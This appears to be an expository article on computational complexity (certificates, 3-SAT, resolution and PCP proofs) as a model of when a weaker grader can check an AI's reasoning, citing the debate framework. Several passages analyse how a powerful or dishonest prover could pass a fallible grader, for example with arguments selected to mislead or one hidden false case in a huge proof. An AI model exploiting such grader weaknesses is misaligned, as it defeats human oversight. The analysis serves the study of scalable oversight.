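# Short certificates, game trees and interactive proofs as models of when reasoning can be checked

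## What it means for a reasoning step to be cheaper to check than to find

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them and by how hard it is to check a proposed solution. Researchers in AI safety use it to study how a person or program can supervise the reasoning of an AI system that is better at the task than the supervisor. Such supervision depends on the difference between the work needed to find a reasoning step and the work needed to check it.

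Suppose an AI writes "391 is 17 times 23" partway through a longer argument. Anyone can check this in a few seconds by multiplying, regardless of how the AI found the two numbers. Now suppose the AI is analysing a chess position and writes "this knight move wins". That claim covers every reply the opponent could make, and every reply after that, up to mate. The AI can add a sample line of play or a paragraph about weak squares, but the opponent may choose a reply that the sample leaves out. Unless mate is only a few moves away, a grader who wants to be sure has to work through the replies, which means repeating the work of finding the move.

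The difference matters for how developers train language models. In outcome supervision, they score only the final result. In process supervision, they score the individual steps of the model's reasoning and train the model on those scores, so a mistake lowers the score of the step where it occurs, and a lucky final answer does not make up for bad reasoning. This requires many scores, which often come from a second model trained for the purpose, called a process reward model.

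A grader here is the person, program or other model that scores the reasoning. A local grader judges each step from that step and the text before it, without redoing the search behind it. It can check the multiplication completely. It can also confirm that the knight move is legal, but to say reliably whether the move wins, it would have to play chess about as well as the AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the same point about Go: only a player about as strong as the program AlphaZero can judge its moves.

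### Problems, sizes and certificates

Complexity theory defines "cheaper" precisely by comparing effort across whole families of questions. A yes-or-no problem is one such family. For example, "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" contains a separate question for every choice of N and k. The input length is the number of symbols needed to write the question down, so the number 391 has length three. Effort is measured against length because a method that is quick for small numbers can become impractical as the number of digits grows. Dividing 391 by each prime in turn reaches its factor 17 at the seventh attempt. For the product of two 300-digit primes, the same method would take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions, while multiplying the two primes by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Faster ways of factoring exist, but no published method closes the gap on ordinary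 computers, and online encryption depends on that.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of length n grows no faster than nᵏ, for some fixed k. For school multiplication, k is 2. Trying every setting of n switches takes longer than polynomial time because each extra switch doubles the work. Complexity theorists usually treat polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible". P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, such as whether a times b equals N.

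A certificate, or witness, is a piece of text that lets a polynomial-time checker confirm an answer. It is short if its length is polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates and for which no text makes the checker accept when the true answer is "no". The factor question is in NP because the factor is its own certificate. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example, which is whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, the checker can confirm a "yes" by looking up 44,850 pairs. But even among 1,000 users, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 260 digits, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a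 group than trying them all.

The opposite question, "Is it true that no 300 users are all friends?", is in coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. The names of 300 users who are all friends prove a "no", but there is no obvious short proof of a "yes". A problem can have short certificates for one answer and still be hard to solve. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) places a problem from control engineering among the hardest in coNP and attributes the difficulty to finding the certificate or proving that none exists.

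PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A standard example is whether the player to move can force a win within n moves, and Irving and colleagues list perfect play in turn-limited Go. A program can follow one line of play to its end, note the result, and reuse the same memory for the next line. The search may take longer than the age of the universe, but the program only has to store one line at a time.

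P lies inside NP, because a checker that can solve the problem unaided can ignore the certificate. NP lies inside PSPACE, because a program can try every possible certificate one at a time, reusing the same memory. coNP lies between P and PSPACE for the same two reasons.

### What is proved and what is only believed

Nobody has proved that any two of the classes P, NP, coNP and PSPACE differ. Almost no one in the field expects all four to be equal, but if they were, confirming a winning move would take only polynomial time, as multiplication does.

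P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Konstantin Kakaes reviewed its status in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The nearest thing to a breakthrough had come ten days earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns formulas built only from additions and multiplications, and the proofs show that the permanent of a matrix needs more than polynomially many of those operations. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but concluded that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic computation may be much weaker than ordinary computation. For example, deciding whether even a very shallow logical circuit ever outputs "true" is as hard as anything in NP, whereas a quick randomised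 test can tell whether an algebraic circuit computes something other than zero.

Whether NP equals coNP is also unresolved, partly because a proof that they differ would also prove that P and NP differ. An algorithm that decides a problem also decides its opposite, by swapping "yes" and "no", so if P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP. The main approach to proving that NP and coNP differ is to show, for stronger and stronger systems of logic, that some true statements have no short proofs in them. Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov (2026), in *Efficient adversaries*, report that the existing results of this type work only for very weak systems.

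*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) is a partial result toward separating P from PSPACE. It shows that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be redone in memory of roughly the square root of t. It follows that some problems solvable in memory proportional to n need close to n² steps, whereas the best general bounds before this were of the order of n log n. Separating P from PSPACE requires a problem in PSPACE that cannot be solved in n², n³ or any other fixed power of n steps. Williams notes that this would follow if the square root could be replaced by an arbitrarily small power of t. An OpenAI manuscript of October 2026 lowers the power to two fifths for machines with a single tape. The manuscript is listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), which catalogues 40 groups of results in theoretical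 computer science from that month's release. None of the groups' titles mentions a separation among P, NP, coNP and PSPACE. VP ≠ VNP was still the result of the year in late November, which would be unlikely if NP had been proved different from PSPACE, since that proof would also have separated P from PSPACE.

Aaronson and Fortnow are equally convinced that P ≠ NP, although it remains unproven. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96 per cent. The estimate had been 97 per cent, fell to 95 when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, and rose to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP result. The two disagree about how near a proof is. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote a day after giving that estimate of feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far".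 Fortnow sees no good approach and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Fortnow had already judged, in *Open No More* (2026), that OpenAI's October results brought the question no closer to being settled, and VP ≠ VNP did not change that assessment.

The general claim that short certificates are easier to check than to find is a conjecture. If P equalled NP, this gap would close. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that one could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

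### The human grader as an algorithm

Irving and colleagues connect these classes with the supervision of AI by replacing the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which takes in a statement and returns true or false. The AI can be arbitrarily powerful, and in this model only the signal from H constrains it.

If H answers each question q alone, the AI can only learn to reproduce H(q), and the questions it learns to answer are those in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which people supply the right outputs, such as labels for pictures, and the model imitates them. If H instead judges what the AI shows, the AI looks for a text x that makes H(q, x) true. The AI can now answer questions for which such an x exists exactly when the answer is "yes", which is the definition of NP. The machine learning counterpart is reinforcement learning with a single agent, where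 the model tries things and receives a reward. For example, a person who could never steer an oddly built simulated robot through a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. If two AIs argue before H, adding more rounds further expands the set of questions they can answer, up to PSPACE.

A local grader is the same H given the question, the steps so far and the new step as input. What it can confirm depends on whether that input contains a certificate. H can also check a "yes" more easily than a "no". An AI that has found a group of 300 mutual friends can list them, but an AI that has searched everywhere and found no such group has nothing comparable to show, so H can't distinguish its honest "no" from the "no" of an AI that gave up early.

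Irving and colleagues write that their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and they do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They argue that, in principle, progress could be limited by the strength of the models and our ability to train them rather than by the weakness of the judge. The analogy also relies on some idealisations that matter for grading.

In worst-case complexity, a problem counts as hard if its hardest inputs of each length are hard, even when most of the inputs people care about are easy. Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good tools now solve, or nearly solve, many practical instances of the hardest problems in NP. Likewise, a grader may be able to easily check a knight move that mates in two.

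The classes also describe how the work grows with input size, so they don't measure the difficulty of any single input. Chess on the usual board has a fixed number of positions, so in principle one huge table of answers would solve it. The hardness results concern versions of the game on larger and larger boards. Similarly, if the group size in the Facebook example is fixed at 300, trying every group takes about n³⁰⁰ steps for n users, which is technically polynomial but hopeless in practice. The problem becomes one of the hardest in NP when the group size is part of the input.

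Human graders depart most from the model's assumption that H makes no mistakes. An AI of unlimited power, rewarded whenever H says "true", will find a text that has this effect if one exists. If even one misleading x among trillions convinces H of a false claim, the correspondence with NP fails for that question. A person who correctly judges nearly every argument they come across by chance may do much worse on arguments that an AI has selected to be convincing.

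In this model, whether a grader can judge a type of reasoning without redoing it depends on four things: how long the justification is compared with the problem, how much of it the grader must read, what an honest prover (the strong party arguing for a true claim) must compute to write it, and what one must assume. The assumptions may concern unproved separations between complexity classes, the reliability of the grader or the limits of a dishonest prover. For a factorisation, the justification is two numbers, and the grader reads both. The prover has to factor, which is the hard part when the numbers are long. Accepting the answer requires no assumption beyond correct arithmetic. Claiming that the answer was easier to check than to find does require a further assumption, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

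## A satisfiable formula, whose solution is its own certificate

The standard example of a problem with short certificates is 3-SAT. It concerns variables that can each be true or false, and a list of rules, the clauses. Each clause offers up to three alternatives. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies a clause if at least one of the alternatives holds. The clauses together make up a formula, which is satisfiable if some assignment satisfies all of them at once. Here is a formula with four variables and five clauses:

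1. x₁ is false, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true.
2. x₁ is false, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true.
3. x₁ is false, or x₄ is false, or x₂ is true.
4. x₂ is true, or x₃ is true, or x₄ is true.
5. x₂ is false, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is false.

Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments. The plainest search starts with everything true and works down the list, changing the last variable fastest.

| Attempt | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | First clause it breaks |
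|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | 5 |
| 2 | true | true | true | false | 2 |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | 1 |
| 4 | true | true | false | false | 1 |
| 5 | true | false | true | true | 3 |
| 6 | true | false | true | false | 2 |
| 7 | true | false | false | true | 3 |
| 8 | true | false | false | false | 4 |
| 9 | false | true | true | true | 5 |
| 10 | false | true | true | false | none |

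A checker can check the tenth row without the first nine. Clauses 1, 2 and 3 hold because x₁ is false, clause 4 because x₂ is true, and clause 5 because x₄ is false. Even reading every alternative in every clause takes only 15 look-ups.

A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. If the formula has 430 clauses, checking one assignment takes at most 1,290 look-ups, which a person could do in an afternoon.

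Branching algorithms are faster than trying every assignment, because they pick a clause and follow up only the ways of satisfying it. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time grows like 1.618ⁿ for n variables. For 100 variables that is about 8 × 10²⁰ steps, or 25,000 years at the same speed. Modern SAT solvers do much better in practice. They find the cause of each failed attempt and skip later attempts that would fail for the same reason, and they settle a random formula of this size in well under a second. But nobody has a method that provably stays fast on every formula as the number of variables grows.

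The certificate is one true-or-false value per variable, and the grader reads all of it, along with the formula. The prover has to find the assignment, but the grader can accept it without assuming anything about the prover's honesty or method. Results about 3-SAT matter well beyond logic because a polynomial-time procedure can translate any problem in NP into it, including the search for 300 mutual friends on Facebook. Complexity theorists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, counts tens of thousands of such problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

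### A short proof that a number is prime

In 3-SAT the certificate is the solution itself, but some certificates are much harder to spot. A factor proves that 391 is not prime. A short certificate can also prove that a number such as 23 is prime, as Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*. This avoids having to rule out every possible factor, which nobody can do one by one for a 300-digit number.

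Pratt's certificate for a prime p contains a number a, the prime factors of p − 1, and a smaller certificate of the same kind for each of those factors. The checker confirms that a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, and that for each prime factor q of p − 1, a^((p−1)/q) leaves a remainder other than 1.

For p = 23, the prime factors of 22 are 2 and 11, and a = 5 works. The checker has three powers to test:

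- 5² = 25 leaves 2, as required for q = 11.
- 5¹¹ is 5 × (5²)⁵, so it leaves the same remainder as 5 × 2⁵ = 160, which is 22. This is the test for q = 2.
- 5²² is (5²)¹¹, so it leaves the same remainder as 2¹¹ = 2,048, which is 1.

These tests prove that 23 is prime. The remainders of 5, 5², 5³ and so on after division by 23 repeat in a cycle, which starts again each time the remainder is 1. Since 5²² leaves 1, the length of the cycle divides 22, so it is 1, 2, 11 or 22. It can't be 1, 2 or 11, because then 5² or 5¹¹ would leave 1, and neither does. The cycle therefore has length 22 and contains every number from 1 to 22. None of these numbers shares a factor greater than 1 with 23, because multiplying a number that did by more 5s would never lead back to 1. So no number from 2 to 22 divides 23.

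The argument relies on 11 being prime, so the certificate has to prove that too. The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, and a = 2 works, since 2¹⁰ leaves 1 on division by 11, while 2⁵ leaves 10 and 2² leaves 4. The certificate must also prove that 5 is prime, and a = 2 works again, since 2⁴ leaves 1 on division by 5 and 2² leaves 4. The checker accepts 2 as prime without proof, and the whole certificate fits on one line.

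The certificate also stays short for large primes. For a prime of 300 digits, it covers fewer than 1,000 odd primes, none longer than the original, and the checker can compute each power by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainders. Writing the certificate can be far more work than checking it, because the prover has to factor p − 1. Pratt's certificates also help prove that a number N has no factor between 2 and k. The proof is a complete list of N's prime factors, all larger than k, with a certificate for each. The question of whether N has a factor in that range is therefore in coNP as well as in NP.

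In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides, without a certificate, whether a number is prime. The apparent lack of a short certificate for a claim is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### Valid steps and promising steps

The checker in these examples has a complete solution or proof. A grader who scores reasoning step by step has to judge each step before the later steps exist. Suppose an AI starts on the four-variable formula by writing "set x₁ to true". The grader can ask whether the step is valid, meaning that it follows from what came before or, for a choice like this one, that the rules permit it. The grader can also ask whether the step has promise, meaning that the goal can still be reached after it.

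The step is valid. It breaks no clause, and each clause still has at least two alternatives open. But it has no promise, as the first eight rows of the table show. Once x₁ is true, clause 1 makes x₃ true if x₂ is true, clause 2 makes x₄ true if x₃ is true, and clause 3 makes x₂ true if x₄ is true. So x₂, x₃ and x₄ must all have the same value, but clause 4 forbids them all being false and clause 5 forbids them all being true.

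Suppose the AI continues, "x₂ is true as well, so x₃ must be true". The grader can confirm this deduction by reading clause 1, although the attempt can no longer succeed. In mathematical reasoning, too, a step can be valid without being useful. "Let us try induction" is always a permissible move, but it may take a long time to find out whether it helps.

In this small formula, the grader can see the dead end by following five clauses. For larger formulas, judging promise is as hard as solving the formula, up to a factor of n. The proof uses a technique that complexity theorists call self-reduction. Imagine a grader who can always tell whether a partial assignment extends to a full solution. Anyone could use that grader to solve the formula:

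1. Ask whether setting x₁ to true has promise. If so, set it to true, and otherwise set it to false.
2. Keep that value and ask the same about x₂, then about x₃, and so on to the last variable.
3. Check the finished assignment against the clauses.

If the formula is satisfiable, it stays satisfiable after each variable is set. When the grader answers "no", every solution that agrees with the earlier choices has the current variable false, so setting it to false rules out none of them. If the final check fails, the original formula has no solution. In the example, the grader answers "no" for x₁, "yes" for x₂, "yes" for x₃ and "no" for x₄, which gives the solution in row 10 after four questions. A formula with 100 variables takes 100 questions. If the grader needed only polynomial time per question, the procedure would run in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

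The reduction also works in the other direction. Filling in the values chosen so far leaves a smaller formula, so anyone who can solve 3-SAT can judge whether a partial assignment is promising by solving that formula.

The argument also applies to a grader who is occasionally wrong. If the grader is right 99 times out of 100 and the errors fall at random, the probability that all 100 answers are correct is about 37 per cent. The final check detects any failure, and taking the variables in a different order gives another try, so a few tries would usually be enough. A fast grader this accurate would therefore give us a fast solver. But the result concerns the hardest formulas, and a grader may judge promise well on easier ones.

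An AI can prove that a step had promise by finishing the solution, but a local grader has to score the step before seeing the rest. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a step lacked promise. In row 9 of the table, the first choice, setting x₁ to false, was right, but the attempt still ends in a broken clause. Proving that a step had no promise requires showing that every continuation fails. That means proving a formula unsatisfiable, and nobody knows of short certificates for that in general. So it matters a lot whether the step labels in a model's training data record validity or promise.

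### The size of the gap

The usual conjecture about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Each extra variable would then multiply the work by a fixed factor, on average. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which only requires the work to grow faster than every fixed power of n.

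ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own within a day. Each refutation is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where o(n) is a quantity that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. The exponent is at most a constant times n · log log n / √(log n). Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, though OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound.

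Other researchers soon found simpler arguments. Fortnow recommends starting with Ryan O'Donnell's (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Cook reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who worked with ChatGPT (*An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain the idea behind one of OpenAI's two methods with three on/off switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the settings that obey each rule separately and multiply the counts. For 100 switches in two unconnected halves, this reduces the number of settings to check from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2 × 2⁵⁰. But the two rules here share switch 2, and hard formulas don't split into unconnected parts either.

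The algorithm therefore changes the problem gradually. For each setting, it scores each rule 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, then multiplies the scores. The sum of these products over all settings is the count. Next, it replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. The total now depends on T and equals 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm also computes the slope there, −2, and follows the line back to T = 0 to get the true count, 5. With more variables, the line becomes a curve that takes more points and slopes to determine, and most of the difficulty is in computing them in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The bound given above comes from OpenAI's other method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

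The refutation narrows the conjectured gap between finding and checking, but a very large one may remain. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT, it states that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from n to n⁰·⁹⁹ or any other fixed power of n below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n⁰·⁹⁹. Brunner and colleagues prove that many lower bounds derived from ETH also follow from the older hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

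P versus NP also remains open, since the new running time is still far more than polynomial. The algorithms don't speed up every problem in NP either. Computational Complexity gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, for which the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

Some other conclusions have lost their support. ETH implied that trying every group is close to the best possible way to find k mutual friends among n users. Fortnow points out that such statements may still be true, but they now need a different justification.

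*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists two similar conjectures that failed in the same month as ETH. One was a stronger version of ETH. The other concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, which researchers had expected to take about n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponent to 1.9992. The main evidence for conjectures like these is that people have looked for a faster method and failed. Most beliefs about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one rest on the same kind of evidence, so a safety argument should not depend on the gap being a particular size.

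### Whether growth rates matter at real sizes

The refutation of ETH is a good test of the objection that we can infer little from growth rates about inputs of a definite size. It changed a growth rate that hundreds of results relied on, and researchers have calculated what the change means for actual formulas.

A constant in the exponent of the new bound determines how large a formula must be for the algorithm to be useful. Dias and Lima calculate that if this constant were 3, OpenAI's general bound would beat trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider works from the algorithm's own parameters instead and finds that the version with the best bound carries out an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number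 with more than 39,000 digits.

Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improved it and compared the result with the best earlier algorithms. The three calculations use different measures, so the thresholds below are not directly comparable.

| Algorithm | What changes above the threshold | Threshold | Source |
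|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version with the best bound | It stops being an exhaustive search | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses | Szeider |
| OpenAI, same version, few clauses per variable | Its proved running time can fall below 2ⁿ | 2 to the power of a billion variables and clauses | Dias and Lima |
| Anthropic, improved, as many clauses as variables | Its bound beats the best earlier algorithms | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses | Majdoddin |
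| Anthropic, improved, 3-SAT in general | Its bound beats the best earlier algorithms | about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables | Majdoddin |

Majdoddin shows that, for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's, no choice of constants gives a gain on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Both companies' papers state that the algorithms are not meant for use.

The objection is largely right about growth rates. A central hypothesis about the difficulty of 3-SAT turned out to be false, but no formula that anyone could write down became easier to solve. A resolution of P versus NP might have just as little practical effect. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to run, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

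The argument about validity and promise doesn't depend on growth rates, so the objection doesn't apply to it. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, 100 correct judgements of promise and 1,290 look-ups produce a solution, whether or not P equals NP. If solving some such formula takes at least a million seconds by any available method, at least one of those judgements must take about 10,000 seconds or more. If a solver can settle the formula in a second, a grader can judge the promise of each step by running the solver, but that grader is redoing the search and is no longer local.

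## An unsatisfiable formula, whose proof is long but checkable line by line

Someone can prove that a formula has a solution by showing one, but proving that it has none is harder. Suppose an AI that plans deliveries reports that its 40-kilometre route is the shortest. The route proves that 40 kilometres is possible, but the AI also has to rule out every route of 39 kilometres or less. The question "Is there a route of at most 39 kilometres?" is in NP, so it can be translated into a 3-SAT formula, and the AI is in effect claiming that this formula is unsatisfiable.

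A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable has a proof that a checker can go through one line at a time. The simplest system for writing such proofs, resolution, has a single rule. If one clause has "x" as an alternative and another has "not x", the rule removes those two alternatives and merges the rest into a new clause. For example, "x or y" and "not x or z" give "y or z". If x is true, z must be true to satisfy the second clause, and if x is false, y must be true to satisfy the first. A resolution proof starts from the formula's clauses and applies the rule until it reaches a clause with no alternatives, which no assignment can satisfy.

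Here is a complete proof that four clauses on two variables contradict one another:

| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not y | given |
| 3 | not x or y | given |
| 4 | not x or not y | given |
| 5 | x | lines 1 and 2, striking out y |
| 6 | not x | lines 3 and 4, striking out y |
| 7 | no alternatives left | lines 5 and 6, striking out x |

A grader can check line 6 using only lines 3 and 4, without knowing how the prover found it. Resolution can also prove that a step could not lead to a satisfying assignment. In the formula with four variables and five clauses, setting x₁ to true was a dead end. Eight applications of the rule lead from the five clauses to "x₁ is false", so a grader who receives those eight lines can confirm the dead end without searching.

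Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof, because a failed search for a satisfying assignment can be turned into one. Each branch ends when the choices so far violate a clause. Where the search split on a variable, the resolution rule combines the clauses from the two branches into one without that variable. With n variables there are at most 2ⁿ branches, so fewer than 2ⁿ new lines are enough, and no line needs more than n alternatives. For 100 variables, each line is easy to check, but the proof may have about 10³⁰ lines.

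### How long the shortest proof must be

In resolution, even a cleverer prover can't always find a proof much shorter than the record of a search. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n pigeons can't sit in n − 1 holes without two sharing. Its negation, written as a formula, has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and the others forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. For 101 pigeons and 100 holes, that makes 10,100 variables and 505,101 clauses.

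Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of these formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution proofs. Worrell, in lecture notes from Oxford, proves that the proof length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The formula's length grows with the cube of that number, so the proof length grows more slowly relative to the formula's length. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound "superpolynomial" and credit later authors with exponential ones.

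People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they can count, but a resolution clause can only refer to particular pigeons in particular holes. Extended resolution removes this limit by letting the prover define new variables as abbreviations, and Haken notes that the same formulas have extended resolution proofs of polynomial length. One such proof starts from the assumption that n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes without sharing, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. New variables describe the resulting arrangement, in which n − 1 pigeons fit into n − 2 holes. Repeating this step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is a contradiction.

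The length of a proof therefore depends on the language the prover uses. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, asked whether there is a language in which every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof. Their broad definition of a proof system covers any polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one text for each unsatisfiable formula and no text for a satisfiable one. They showed that a system with polynomial-length proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas exists exactly when NP = coNP.

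If some proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every unsatisfiable formula, those proofs are short certificates of unsatisfiability. Every problem in coNP translates into the question of whether a formula is unsatisfiable, so every "yes" answer in coNP would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate of some kind, and the program that checks these certificates is a proof system.

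Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system has this property. They also proved that proofs can be translated between the usual textbook systems of logic with the same connectives with only polynomial growth, so switching between these systems doesn't help. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, then for any proof format that can be checked efficiently, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability. A better format can still allow short proofs for particular families of formulas, as it does for the pigeonhole formulas.

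In 1979 the best known upper bound on proof length was exponential for every proof system. That changed in October 2026, when Anthropic published an algorithm that counts the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps. If a run ends with a count of zero, its full record proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, and a checker can confirm each step from the ones before it. These records are shorter than exponential but far longer than polynomial. They aren't resolution proofs, so they don't contradict the lower bounds for resolution.

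### A proof of 200 terabytes

The best-known example of a very long proof of this kind concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

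One half of the result is much harder to check than the other. A computer can check a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. For 7,825, Heule and colleagues wrote a formula with one variable per number and two clauses per triple, one forbidding all red and the other all blue. After simplification, it had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. Their program split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers, and a SAT solver refuted each case. The search took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores.

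SAT solvers can write down each clause they derive, so an honest prover gets the proof as a by-product of the search. This proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 hours. It was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that describes the cases. Anyone can use the file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours and then check it.

Checking the proof thus took nearly half as long as finding it, and a reader who has to regenerate the proof first saves even less time. The main benefit of checking is that nobody has to trust the solver, a complicated program with hand-tuned settings.

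The checks were also less local than in plain resolution, because each line adds or deletes a clause without naming the earlier lines that justify it. The checker has to search all the clauses currently in force for the justification. Some lines don't follow from the earlier ones. For example, the proof can fix the colour of the number 2,520 at the start because red and blue are interchangeable. For such a line, the checker confirms that adding the clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

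*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a stricter check. The researchers regenerated the proof and converted it into a format that states the justification for each line, increasing its size from 175 to 389 terabytes. They then ran a formally verified checker on it. The checker needed no more than 67 megabytes of memory but took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as regenerating the proof. Simple checks on small pieces of text can therefore take more processor time in total than the search that produced the text.

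Heule later produced a proof about ten times as large. *Schur Number Five* (2018) shows that five colours are enough to colour the numbers from 1 to 160 so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, but not enough for the numbers from 1 to 161. The proof that five colours are not enough takes up two petabytes, and a formally verified checker confirmed it too.

### Why a sample of the lines is not enough

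Checking a small random sample of a 200-terabyte proof is unlikely to expose a single false case. In the Pythagorean triples problem, Heule and colleagues found that exactly one of the same million cases had a solution for the numbers up to 7,824. A dishonest prover who claimed that the numbers up to 7,824 had no solution either could supply 999,999 correct refutations and cheat in the remaining case. A grader who checked 1,000 cases at random would catch the cheat one time in 1,000, and would have to check half a million for an even chance.

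A single unsupported line can make the conclusion of an ordinary proof worthless, even if every line after it follows correctly. Checking only the other lines would not reveal the error.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, shows that a prover can rewrite a formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correctly rewritten proof. If no correct proof of the stated length exists, it rejects with a probability of at least one half, whatever the prover has written. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

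The rewriting spreads every flaw across the whole text. A simple encoding shows how. Take a string of bits, and for every set of positions write 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. Here are the encodings of two strings that differ only in their last bit:

| String | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
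| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

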